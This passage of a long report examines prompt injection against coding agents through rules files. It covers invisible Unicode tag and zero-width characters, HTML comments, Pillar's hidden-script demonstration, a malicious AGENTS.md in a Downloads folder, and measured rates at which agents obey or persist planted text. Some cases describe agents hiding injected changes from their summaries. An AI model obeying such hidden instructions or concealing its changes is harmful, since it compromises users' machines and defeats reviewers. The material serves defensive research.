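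If an agent applies an outdated rule to only some of the new functions it writes, the project ends up with two conventions. The next agent to read the code will find examples of both.

### Lines that mark strangers' contributions

A public project's rules file also applies to agents run by people the maintainers have never met. In 2026, two Linux projects used their rules files to find contributions that nobody had read.

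One was systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. Its maintainers added a line to AGENTS.md in a test version of release 262. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) reports that an agent that changes any source file must add a note at the top of the README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." The finished release followed on 22 September. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the measure as a way to identify AI-generated code that no person has properly reviewed.

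Suppose a stranger downloads systemd and asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent software loads AGENTS.md, and the agent fixes the bug and adds the note to the README. If the stranger reads the changes before submitting them, they notice the note and delete it. If they don't, the note arrives with the pull request and the maintainers know that the stranger didn't read the changes. The maintainers care because, under systemd's contribution policy, contributors must own their code fully and be able to explain why they wrote it as they did.

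In version 260.1, systemd's AGENTS.md had a rule that people should add an instruction only after seeing an agent get that point wrong. The new line, by contrast, doesn't help an agent write better code, and it is useful to the maintainers only when a contributor has overlooked it.

NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, had done something similar shortly before. According to Churchill, who cites the news site Phoronix and the projects' own files, the maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a line requiring bots to include "biblioklept", a rare word for a book thief, in all text they write for the project, such as commit messages and review replies. The project's automated checks search submissions for the word.

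The maintainers wrote these instructions openly in their own files, so they are not an attack. But they work the same way an attack would, because a single line can direct the agents of everyone who works on a copy of the project, including people who never open the file.

We don't know how often strangers' agents comply, because Churchill doesn't say how many submissions were caught. McMillan's experiment is a rough guide, because its `// @tracked` mark also does nothing for the task. Sonnet 4.6 added the mark 82.6% of the time when the task called for only one new function.

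Churchill argues that a contributor's agent must either mark its work or break the project's rules. But a contributor can delete AGENTS.md before starting the agent, or search the result for the marker word and remove it. The contributor would also find out if the agent mentioned unusual instructions in its final reply. A missing README note proves only that someone or something removed it, not that a person read the rest of the change.

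## How can a file contain instructions that a reader cannot see?

A rules file can contain text that never appears on the screen, because the program that displays the file and the software that sends it to a model treat some characters differently. By contrast, anyone who opens the AGENTS.md of systemd or NetworkManager can read the line that marks strangers' contributions.

### From number to shape

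A computer stores every character as a number. Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns these numbers, which are called code points and written in base 16 after "U+". The letter h is U+0068. To display an h, a program looks up the shape for that number in a font. Some code points have no shape, so the program draws nothing, not even a gap.

The agent software sends a file's characters to the model without rendering them in a font. A component called the tokenizer turns them into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. A character that is invisible on screen still produces tokens, so the model receives it unless some program removes it first.

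Three families of characters are useful for hiding text, and all of them also have legitimate uses.

| Family | Ordinary use | How it can mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flag emoji, such as Scotland's | Each stands for an ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark but draws nothing |
| Zero-width characters | Joining or separating letters in Persian and Indic scripts, and combining emoji | Two of them can stand for 0 and 1 and so encode any text |
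| Direction controls | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | The screen shows the characters in a different order from the one in the file |

Tag characters duplicate the basic English character set. Adding E0000 to a letter's code point gives the matching tag character, in a range that "virtually no font renders", according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). A sequence of tag characters can spell out a whole sentence.

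Zero-width text is harder for a model to read because the model has to turn a long string of zeros and ones back into letters. Variation selectors, which choose between versions of a character, such as a plain or coloured emoji, can hide data in a similar way.

An attacker can use direction controls to disguise a line by changing the order in which its letters appear, but every letter stays visible on the screen. For example, if a file contains "abc" after a control that forces right-to-left order, the screen shows "cba" while the model receives "abc".

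The program used to view a file also affects whether a character is invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of them. Some editors, including Visual Studio Code, highlight such characters.

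Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, compared what an agent's user sees in the descriptions of outside tools with what the model receives. The user reads a description once and approves the tool, and the software then passes the description to the model. Rashidi planted instructions in the descriptions in eight ways. All eight reached the model's context, but only the version in tag characters was missing from what the user saw. The experiment did not measure whether a model would obey the hidden instructions.

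### The word "hi" in tag characters

The table shows how UTF-8, the usual way of turning code points into bytes, stores the word "hi" in ordinary letters and in tag characters.

| Character | Code point | Bytes in the file | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | U+0068 | 68 | 1 byte |
| i | U+0069 | 69 | 1 byte |
| Tag h | U+E0068 | F3 A0 81 A8 | 4 bytes |
| Tag i | U+E0069 | F3 A0 81 A9 | 4 bytes |

Suppose an AGENTS.md contains only the line "Run the tests." Including spaces and the full stop, the line is 14 characters and 14 bytes long. If someone adds "hi" in tag characters at the end, the file looks the same but is now 22 bytes long. A reader can tell from the eight extra bytes that the file contains something the screen doesn't show.

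A hidden sentence of 100 characters adds 400 bytes to the file. Zero-width text takes more space because each letter needs eight three-byte characters, so "hi" would add 48 bytes.

The comparison works best for a short file in plain English, where the number of bytes is close to the number of visible characters. Emoji and Chinese characters also take several bytes each, so a large size is weak evidence of hidden text in a file that contains them. An extra 400 bytes are also easy to miss in a rules file of several thousand. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) recommends a more direct check, which is to open the file in a hex editor, a program that shows the file's bytes.

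### From compilers to chatbots

This kind of concealment is older than coding agents. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described Trojan Source, an attack that puts invisible characters that control text direction in source code. A reviewer sees the code in one order and the compiler processes it in another, so a line that looks like a harmless comment can contain code that runs.

In 2024, Riley Goodside showed that tag characters could deliver instructions to a chatbot. ChatGPT generated an image in response to an invisible request in a short pasted text. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, described the finding and suggested that models can read these characters because their training data contained some.

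Later that year, Rehberger leaked a user's data from Microsoft Copilot by using tag characters to hide the data in links. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the end of August, according to a news report cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024).

### The Rules File Backdoor

The security company Pillar applied the technique to rules files in March 2025. Karliner (2025) named it the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Pillar's researchers wrote a Cursor rule that looked like ordinary advice on good HTML and added instructions in invisible characters. They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page.

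The page Cursor wrote contained a script tag that makes a visitor's browser download and run code from a site the attacker controlled. Cursor's reply to the developer didn't mention the tag. A video shows the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and instructed the agent not to mention it. Because the agent's silence was part of the attack, it doesn't show how often an agent would fail to mention such a change without that instruction.

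Karliner lists zero-width joiners and direction markers among the characters used for such attacks, but doesn't say which ones the demonstration file contained. Pillar, which sells security products, didn't publish success rates. Its demonstration shows that the attack could work on both products at the time, but not how often it worked.

Pillar's page also contains a hidden instruction for a model to print twenty evil emoji and add a joke about getting hacked. It is written in tag characters after the title of a link to Rehberger's tool in the list of references. The visible 70-character title would normally take up 70 bytes, but the hidden text adds about 240 bytes. A person reading the page sees only the title, while a model asked to summarise the page may also receive the instruction.

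#### How the vendors replied

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, but on 8 March Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Pillar published its findings on 18 March.

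GitHub's answer is partly convincing, because a developer who read the new page's code could have found the script tag. But it doesn't apply to the rules file, because a developer can't review text that the editor doesn't display. Karliner notes that GitHub's own pages for approving pull requests didn't display the hidden text either.

On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises users to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and to check that they are necessary. GitHub's announcement links to Pillar's research and to Rehberger's work on tag characters for background.

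The warning helps people who look at the file on GitHub's website, but a developer who downloads a project from the command line and starts an agent in it may never see it.

### Which models still read invisible text?

Rehberger tested several coding agents in 2025 and 2026. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok models could read tag characters as instructions. OpenAI appeared to be the only large vendor that removed the characters before they reached the model. Companies that built agents on other vendors' models had to remove the characters themselves, and not all did.

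The table also draws on *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* and *Scary Agent Skills*, all from Embrace The Red.

| Product | What happened with tag characters | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amp, from Sourcegraph | Hidden text made it look up a secret key and send it out | Amp now cleans its input (2025) |
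| Amazon Q Developer | It followed hidden text in a file, less reliably than visible text | Amazon reported a fix by 8 August 2025 |
| Jules, from Google | It followed hidden text in a GitHub issue, added a function and ran the code | No fix as of mid-August 2025 |
| Claude Code | It followed hidden text in a skill file in early February 2026, but detected and refused it on 10 February | Unclear whether the change was deliberate |

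Google had known about the underlying behaviour since 22 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red, Gemini models rarely followed such text at first, but Gemini 2.5 often did. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack this way.

For the Claude Code test, Rehberger took a skill file (SKILL.md) on security practices from OpenAI's own collection and added an invisible instruction to download and run a script. Claude Code followed the instruction, with automatic approval of commands switched on. When he tried again about a week later, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. The chat service claude.ai had no such protection for skills at that time. The test didn't cover CLAUDE.md, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code also catches invisible text in a rules file.

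The security company FireTail got different results for Claude. In its 2025 tests, tag characters worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Text hidden in emoji worked on fewer products. FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) lists Gemini as vulnerable, Grok as vulnerable on a second attempt, and Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude as resistant. FireTail and Rehberger report only whether an attack worked, not how often, so a difference in wording or luck could explain why their results for Claude differ.

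#### A test with rates

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models obey invisible instructions. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a specific wrong answer. The instruction was written in either tag characters or zero-width characters. In some conditions, the system prompt mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. In half of the comparison, the model also had a tool for running Python code. Graves collected 8,308 responses from five models and counted those that contained only the hidden answer.

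| Model | Obeyed without Python | Obeyed with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With Python, a model can write a few lines of code that turn the hidden characters back into letters. Coding agents can normally run code, so the right-hand column is more relevant. However, most of the responses in these averages came from tests that included a hint. When there was no hint, the models obeyed the hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time without Python and between 0% and 11% of the time with it.

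The lower figures are probably closer to what an attacker could expect from a purely invisible instruction. An attacker who controls a rules file could put the hint in its visible text, but a reviewer could then see part of the attack.

The type of character mattered too. With Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but about 70% of the ones in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers may handle the characters differently. Rehberger's observation suggests a simpler explanation for GPT-5.2, which is that OpenAI may remove tag characters before the text reaches the model. If so, removing tag characters still left zero-width characters as a way to hide instructions.

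Wording such as "ignore all previous instructions" lowered Opus's rate of obedience from 32.0% to 23.9% but raised Sonnet's from 43.7% to 59.6%, so obviously hostile wording doesn't make every model less likely to obey. All five models tested are older, and none of these tests measured how often a current coding agent obeys invisible text in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

#### How often people use it

Invisible instructions are rare in public projects. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories, and their detector flagged invisible characters in 1,777 of them. They decoded every case by hand and found that almost all had legitimate uses, such as emoji and Persian spelling. Most of the rest demonstrated known tricks.

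The only real instruction among them was for an agent reading the README to praise every change by a particular contributor, address the project's author by an honorific title and keep these instructions confidential. Rehberger likewise found nothing malicious in a scan of two public collections of skill files. Neither search covered rules files specifically.

### Text that disappears when the page is formatted

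An attacker can hide text without special characters by putting it in an HTML comment. GitHub displays Markdown files such as AGENTS.md as formatted pages, which leave out these comments. People can still read them in the raw file or in the line-by-line changes in a pull request.

In the same study, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text addressed to AI systems in the READMEs of 107 repositories. In 105 of these, the text was in an HTML comment. One of the other two used the invisible characters described above, and the other used page styling. GitHub ignores this styling but some package sites and editors apply it, so the same README can show a passage in one place and hide it in another.

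Most of this text isn't an attack. In 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, the researchers found 2,281 cases of HTML comments containing text aimed at AI systems, and classified 43 (2%) as attacks. About two thirds of the 2,281 were messages from projects to their own agents. In a pull request for pandas-stubs, a set of type definitions for a Python library, someone hid a complete plan for the agent, with a heading that called it "invisible to human reviewers". The plan seems harmless, but a reviewer and an agent reading that pull request would see different text.

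These counts can't show how rare tag characters are in issues and pull requests, because the detector looked only for HTML comments there.

Whether a comment reaches the model depends on the software. Claude Code removes block-level comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, but Anthropic lists two exceptions: comments inside a code block stay in the text, and an agent that opens CLAUDE.md with its file-reading tool receives all the comments as tool output.

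GitHub's products have differed in the same way. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) found that Copilot's coding agent received issues without their HTML comments. But SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that hidden comments did reach Copilot Chat, and that a researcher at Legit Security used them to control its answers.

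Models may act on comments that reach them. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a malicious comment to a skill file for formatting code. When asked for formatting, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both proposed actions from the comment, such as listing the computer's stored settings, which can include passwords. Neither did so when given the file without the comment. The researchers reported only one outcome per model and condition, and they counted a proposal as a success even though nothing ran.

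Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks from issues and pull requests against five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded once they removed the HTML comments, because the model no longer received the instruction.

### Long files and ordinary sentences

A reviewer can also miss an instruction that is visible. Some projects have thousands of words of instructions, partly in imported files, and a reviewer may not read them all.

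A line is harder for people to find in a longer file, but file length had no significant effect on how often Claude Code followed the `// @tracked` instruction in McMillan's experiment. That instruction was harmless, so the result may not apply to a malicious one, which a model might refuse wherever it appears.

A reviewer may also read a harmful instruction and approve it, because a sentence that recommends a bad practice can look like any other rule. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* shows that a single plain line in the instruction file can make Copilot add backdoor code.

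Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested a subtler version by writing rules files that discouraged safety checks in C and C++ programs. According to these files, only the component that first receives data should check it, and internal functions should use it without further checks. If an internal function doesn't check that a position lies within a list, a malformed input can make it read or overwrite memory outside the list. A reviewer might miss this danger by taking the instruction for a preference about speed or tidiness.

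The files covered 12 kinds of weakness, each in a mild and a forceful version, and avoided words such as "security" and "attack". Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, attempted 36 programming tasks with each version and with no file. Compared with no file, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. In 30 pairs of attempts, only one of the two solutions was secure, and in 15 of those pairs it was the one written with the file.

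This may mean the files had little effect, but the experiment was too small to tell. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and the researchers say a difference of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance.

The agents differed more clearly in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the rules file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault.

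The other two models rarely named the file in their final messages, though they often named it in their reasoning, which a developer may not read. In its reasoning, DeepSeek called the forceful version an attack in a third of sessions, but it never called the mild one an attack. The two models called the file an attack in 18 sessions, but named it in the final message in only four of those. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. In one case, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file and still wrote an insecure solution, although its attempt without any file had been secure.

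Harmful instructions in ordinary wording are also hard for software to filter. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some defences look for instructions in text that should contain only data. An instruction may stand out in an email, but nearly every line of a skill file is an instruction, as is much of a rules file. A filter would have to judge whether each instruction is good, which is the part of the job that the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' benchmark did poorly.

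## What have planted instructions made agents do?

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack that also relied on ordinary wording. Someone had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder of a company's computer, where an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Monitoring software stopped the agent just before it installed the package. Forever Security sells that software and says that none of the package's code ran.

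### The file in the Downloads folder

The file looked like a long set of routine engineering guidelines. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), one section near the end contained instructions to install the package and add an entry to Codex's own settings. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so if the agent had complied, later Codex sessions would have run the attacker's command in any project, even after someone deleted the file.

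Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder, under a name the site's operator chooses, without the user clicking anything. The firm built a page that does this, and the news site BleepingComputer tested it. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without a permission prompt, though they displayed a notification, while Brave showed a prompt first. The test shows that the route works, but not that the attacker used it. A person could also have saved the file without realising what it was.

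If someone starts an agent in their Downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it or to work on something they have just downloaded, the software loads a rules file there in the same way as a project's own rules. Unlike the rules file in a shared project, which has a recorded history and which a colleague may have read, a file in Downloads usually has no history and hasn't been read by a colleague.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. That trust also covers files that arrive later. This is reasonable for a project folder, where new files mostly come from the user or the team, but not for a folder that any website can write to.

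Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Claude Code began loading AGENTS.md in September, so a file with that name can now reach a second product.

Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This doesn't mean that half of developers do, because if the customers are companies, one employee may be enough for a company to count.

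### How often Codex and Claude Code complied

The firm's researchers then tested how often agents obey such a file. They used the attacker's own text to test Codex, but for Claude Code they wrote a new CLAUDE.md inspired by the attacker's file, with a different request. The table shows how much the two tests differed.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | The attacker | The firm's researchers |
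| What it asked for | A change to Codex's settings and the installation of a package | A settings change that sends the agent's requests through another server |
| How it presented the request | As part of the project's engineering guidelines | As the company's internal gateway |
| What an attacker would gain | The ability to run code on the computer | The user's login token, which gives access to their account |
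| How often the agent complied | More than 90% of attempts | About 50% of attempts |

In most of the Codex runs, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opens a calculator. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the agents were given different requests. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that eventually worked on it was very different from the one used on Codex. This suggests that Claude Code would have obeyed the attacker's original request less than half the time, so the gap on an identical request could be wider than the table shows. However, Claude Code normally asks a person to approve this kind of settings change, so a user who reads the prompt and declines would stop an attack that the model would have carried out.

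All the figures come from a company that profits from concern about such attacks, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has checked them independently. It is also unclear what harm the package would have done on a Mac. The planted file started the installation through a macOS program, but David describes the package as part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That fairly describes the model's part, but the agent software controls which folders to trust and which files to load, and its makers could have it treat the Downloads folder differently from a project folder.

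### Files planted by other software

An attacker can plant a rules file through a program on the developer's computer, without needing a website. In a test by NVIDIA, a compromised code library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md there. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs' main functions and to leave the change out of the agent's pull-request summary.

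OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't add much risk, because a compromised library is already dangerous. This is partly convincing, since a library that can write an AGENTS.md can also run harmful code directly. But the agent puts the attacker's change into the project's own source code, in a pull request that looks like the developer's work. If the team later removes the library, the delay will still be there.

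Some planted files take effect without the model following any instructions. Code editors and package managers have configuration files with commands that run automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs a project's dependencies. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that Miasma, a worm that spread through software packages in 2026, used seven of these files to start the same malicious program. The files were for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several other tools. Google Cloud describes a similar file for Cursor inside a supposed coding challenge, which an analyst at its security company Mandiant confirmed as malicious.

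These attacks can be more reliable than a planted AGENTS.md because they don't depend on a model following instructions. For the same reason, they aren't evidence that models follow planted instructions, even when they affect a coding agent.

### Earlier tests

Researchers had shown before the Downloads case that coding agents can obey planted text. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), the study behind the AIShellJack tests, as evidence that tampered development resources can make agents run an attacker's commands. Lee, Kim and colleagues found in *Takedown* (2025) that all eight coding agents they examined accepted instructions from rules files, seven without notifying the user.

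The products and models have changed since then, but agents still carry out harmful steps that look like part of setting up a project. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team showed this with a repository that appeared clean. Claude Code followed the routine set-up steps, which led it to download and run a program that gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes this as a proof of concept, so it gives no success rate.

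### Can a rules file make code less secure?

Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote rules files meant to make agents produce C and C++ code that works but lacks a safety check. A missing check is harder to notice than the installation of a package. The files advised leaving such checks out of internal functions, but this advice had no consistent effect on how many solutions were secure.

The researchers chose 36 tasks, three for each kind of weakness, from 15 repositories in SecRepoBench, a benchmark built on past security flaws in open-source projects. In each task, the agent must write a replacement for a section of code removed from a project. The mild version of the rules file had about 400 words. The forceful version had 600 to 700 and included the claim that every redundant check betrays the architecture.

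A solution counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the flawed version no longer set off an error detector. The project's own tests checked separately whether the code worked. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of solutions passed those tests, so a developer relying on them would have had little warning of a missing safety check.

#### Why one run per task can't settle it

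Three agent configurations, each tested with two versions of the file, gave six comparisons with having no file. Security improved in four of the six, and no shift was larger than three tasks.

A model can give different answers to the same request, so some solutions would change from secure to insecure even if the file had no effect. Suppose an agent writes secure code in 60% of its attempts without a file and in 50% with one, so the file does harm. With one attempt under each condition, there is a 30% chance that only the solution written without the file is secure and a 20% chance that only the solution written with it is. Over 36 such tasks, the first outcome would occur, on average, fewer than four more times than the second.

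A coin-toss calculation gives the same limit of six tasks that the researchers use. If the file does nothing and only one solution in a pair is secure, either one is equally likely to be it. The chances that five or six such pairs would all favour the same condition are

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 3.1\%.$$

Only the second is below the usual 5% threshold. In the experiment, the two solutions differed in security in about one pair in seven, or roughly five of 36 pairs. At that rate, a single comparison would rarely fall below the threshold even if every difference was in the same direction.

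In the combined results, 30 of the 204 pairs differed in security, and they split evenly between those where the solution written with a file was more secure and those where the no-file solution was. If the files had lowered security by 20 percentage points, the no-file solution would have been more secure in about 40 more pairs than the other solution. The experiment is therefore evidence against a very large average effect on these tasks, but it could have missed a drop of a few points.

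#### Did the agents disobey, or did obedience not matter?

The result seems to conflict with Xu and Wu's experiment, in which agents followed outdated conventions in about 90% of choices. One explanation is that models have strong habits about safety checks and ignore advice against them. In Xu and Wu's tasks, for instance, Claude Code often didn't follow the file when the convention concerned money.

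But the crash test measures how secure the code is, not whether the agent followed the file. Each test covers a single known weakness, so an agent could leave out five checks because of the file and still pass, if none of them was the check that prevents the crash. It could also miss that check without having read the file. Claude Code sometimes said in its final message that it had left out checks as CLAUDE.md asked, so the advice had some influence on what it wrote.

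The planted file was the only instruction file in the project, which favoured the attacker in one respect, since a real rules file would surround the bad advice with unrelated rules. The experiment also did not test a harmless rules file, so even a clear change in security might have come from adding any rules file, not from the bad advice. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add that test, blend the advice into genuine files and run each task at least three times.

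### Does the agent warn the developer?

Claude Code often named the rules file in its final messages, but it never called the file an attack, either in its messages or in the summary of its reasoning that the software records. A developer would learn that CLAUDE.md had discouraged a check, but would still have to realise that the advice was bad.

In 18 OpenCode sessions, Qwen or DeepSeek identified the file as an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the same task without a file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of those sessions and from insecure to secure in two. On one task, Qwen identified both versions of the file as a possible prompt injection, but its code went from secure to insecure both times.

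Each task was run only once, so the models' suspicion may have helped in some sessions without showing up in the totals. The models may also have rejected the advice and then made an unrelated mistake, as they do without an attacker. The code still needs testing even when the agent says it ignored a suspicious file.

Agents might mention a rules file less often when it includes instructions not to, as the files in NVIDIA's test and Pillar's demonstration did. A final message that doesn't mention the rules file is therefore weak evidence that the file had no influence.

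### Why the success rates differ so much

The table collects the main results, including two tests that did not use rules files but checked whether an agent acts on a stranger's text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes a test on README files, and Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks they had found in HTML comments.

| Test | What the planted text asked for | Result |
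|---|---|---|
| Forever Security, Codex | Change settings and install a package | Over 90% |
| Help Net Security, README files | Send local data to an outside server | Up to 85% |
| Forever Security, Claude Code | Send the agent's requests through another server | About 50% |
| Nakibly and Babo, HTML comments | Various actions from real attacks | 19% for one small model |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Leave out safety checks | Secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 points |

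#### The action

Unlike the other rows, the last row doesn't give a success rate. An agent would almost never install a particular malicious package without a planted instruction, so the researchers can attribute nearly every installation to the attack. But agents write insecure code even without planted instructions, so the effect of the rules file is the difference between the rates of insecure code with and without it. Both rates vary by chance, and the difference can be close to zero even if the agent follows some of the advice.

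How much the agent has to do also affects whether an attack succeeds. Installing a package takes one command, and the attack succeeds as soon as the agent runs it. General advice weakens a program only if the agent applies it at the one point where a check is essential.

#### The model

Models differ in which requests they refuse. In one firm's tests, Claude resisted the attack that worked on Codex. Graves also found large differences between models in how often they obeyed instructions in invisible characters, and most rarely obeyed without a hint. A rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another, or to the same product after its maker changes the model.

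#### The approval settings

Agent software can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a setting, and it can confine commands to an isolated environment. A test with these protections switched off measures whether the model will follow planted instructions. With them on, the result also depends on how the user responds to requests for approval. When an agent runs on a schedule, there may be no user available to respond.

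In the Downloads case, the attacker tried to remove these obstacles. According to David, the attacker's file instructed Codex to start a second session with the approval prompts and the isolation switched off. It also had a process outside Codex's control install the package. A cautious setting is therefore less useful if the agent can start another session without it.

#### Whether it looks like routine work

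Agents routinely install packages and edit settings, so a harmful request to do either can look like normal work. Codex refused a short request to install a malicious package but usually complied when the same request was in a document of about 13 KB. Markovic attributes the compliance to the document's length and mundane tone.

The firm's tests don't separate the effects of length and tone. McMillan found no clear effect of file length on whether Claude Code added a harmless comment, so length alone may not make an agent more obedient. A longer file may instead provide context that makes a suspicious request seem plausible. Tone did affect DeepSeek in the secure-code experiment, where it called only the forceful file an attack, but neither version led to more consistently secure code than the other.

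The README result suggests that a believable request can succeed even without the authority of a rules file. An agent normally receives a README as tool output, which has low authority, but a developer who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to follow the README's steps. If one of those steps uploads a configuration file, the agent may see no conflict between that step and the user's request.

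#### The attacker's choice

In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that planted text in shared rules files can lead many combinations of agent and model to replace a legitimate package with an attacker's. An attacker can try several versions of the text on their own copy of an agent and publish the one that works best. For a defender, the highest success rate in a test is therefore often more relevant than the average, provided that the test used realistic approval settings.

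A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker. If 1,000 developers each start an agent in a folder with the same planted file, and the agent obeys in 1% of cases, the attacker can expect to succeed against ten of them.

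## Can an agent be led to write a planted instruction into its own files, and does it stay?

In NVIDIA's test, a compromised code library wrote the planted AGENTS.md. An attacker can also try to get the agent itself to write the text. For example, a developer might ask an agent to summarise a web page, and a passage on the page might lead it to add a line to AGENTS.md. The attack does lasting harm only if the agent writes the line and an agent in a later session acts on it. Researchers have measured these two steps separately, and their results for the first step seem to conflict.

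### Getting the text into the file

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, couldn't reliably get Claude Code or Codex to change its own instruction files by showing it outside content. They suggest that agents treat these files as more privileged than other content. They report that such attacks "do not trivially succeed", but give no success rate or number of attempts. In their main experiment, the researchers added the planted text to the files themselves instead of getting the agent to write it.

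*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent will write planted text into its own rules file. The file starts clean, and the agent gets an ordinary task, such as following a release checklist. To do the task, it needs a document or web page that contains the planted text. The attack succeeds if a specific phrase from that text is in the rules file afterwards. In a separate set of cases, the planted text is in the file from the start, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful action.

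Li and colleagues tested coding agents and personal assistants, which handle email, calendars and files. The table shows some of their results for CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in the other products. Each percentage comes from 30 cases.

| Kind of agent | Agent software | Model | Wrote the planted text into the file | Acted on text already in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
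| Coding agent | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 13.3% |
| Personal assistant | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Personal assistant | OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Personal assistant | ZeroClaw | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Personal assistant | ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 23.3% |

Claude Code acted on planted text in 4 of 30 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%. The two columns come from different planted texts, so multiplying their rates doesn't give the chance that an attack works from start to finish.

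The agent software made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the planted text in 86.7% of cases in OpenClaw and 13.3% in Claude Code. Part of the gap may be because it sometimes stopped in Claude Code before reaching the harmful step. It completed only 36.7% of the legitimate tasks in these cases there, compared with 83.3% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 behaved about the same in Codex and OpenClaw, but it never wrote the planted text to AGENTS.md in ZeroClaw, which was designed with security in mind.

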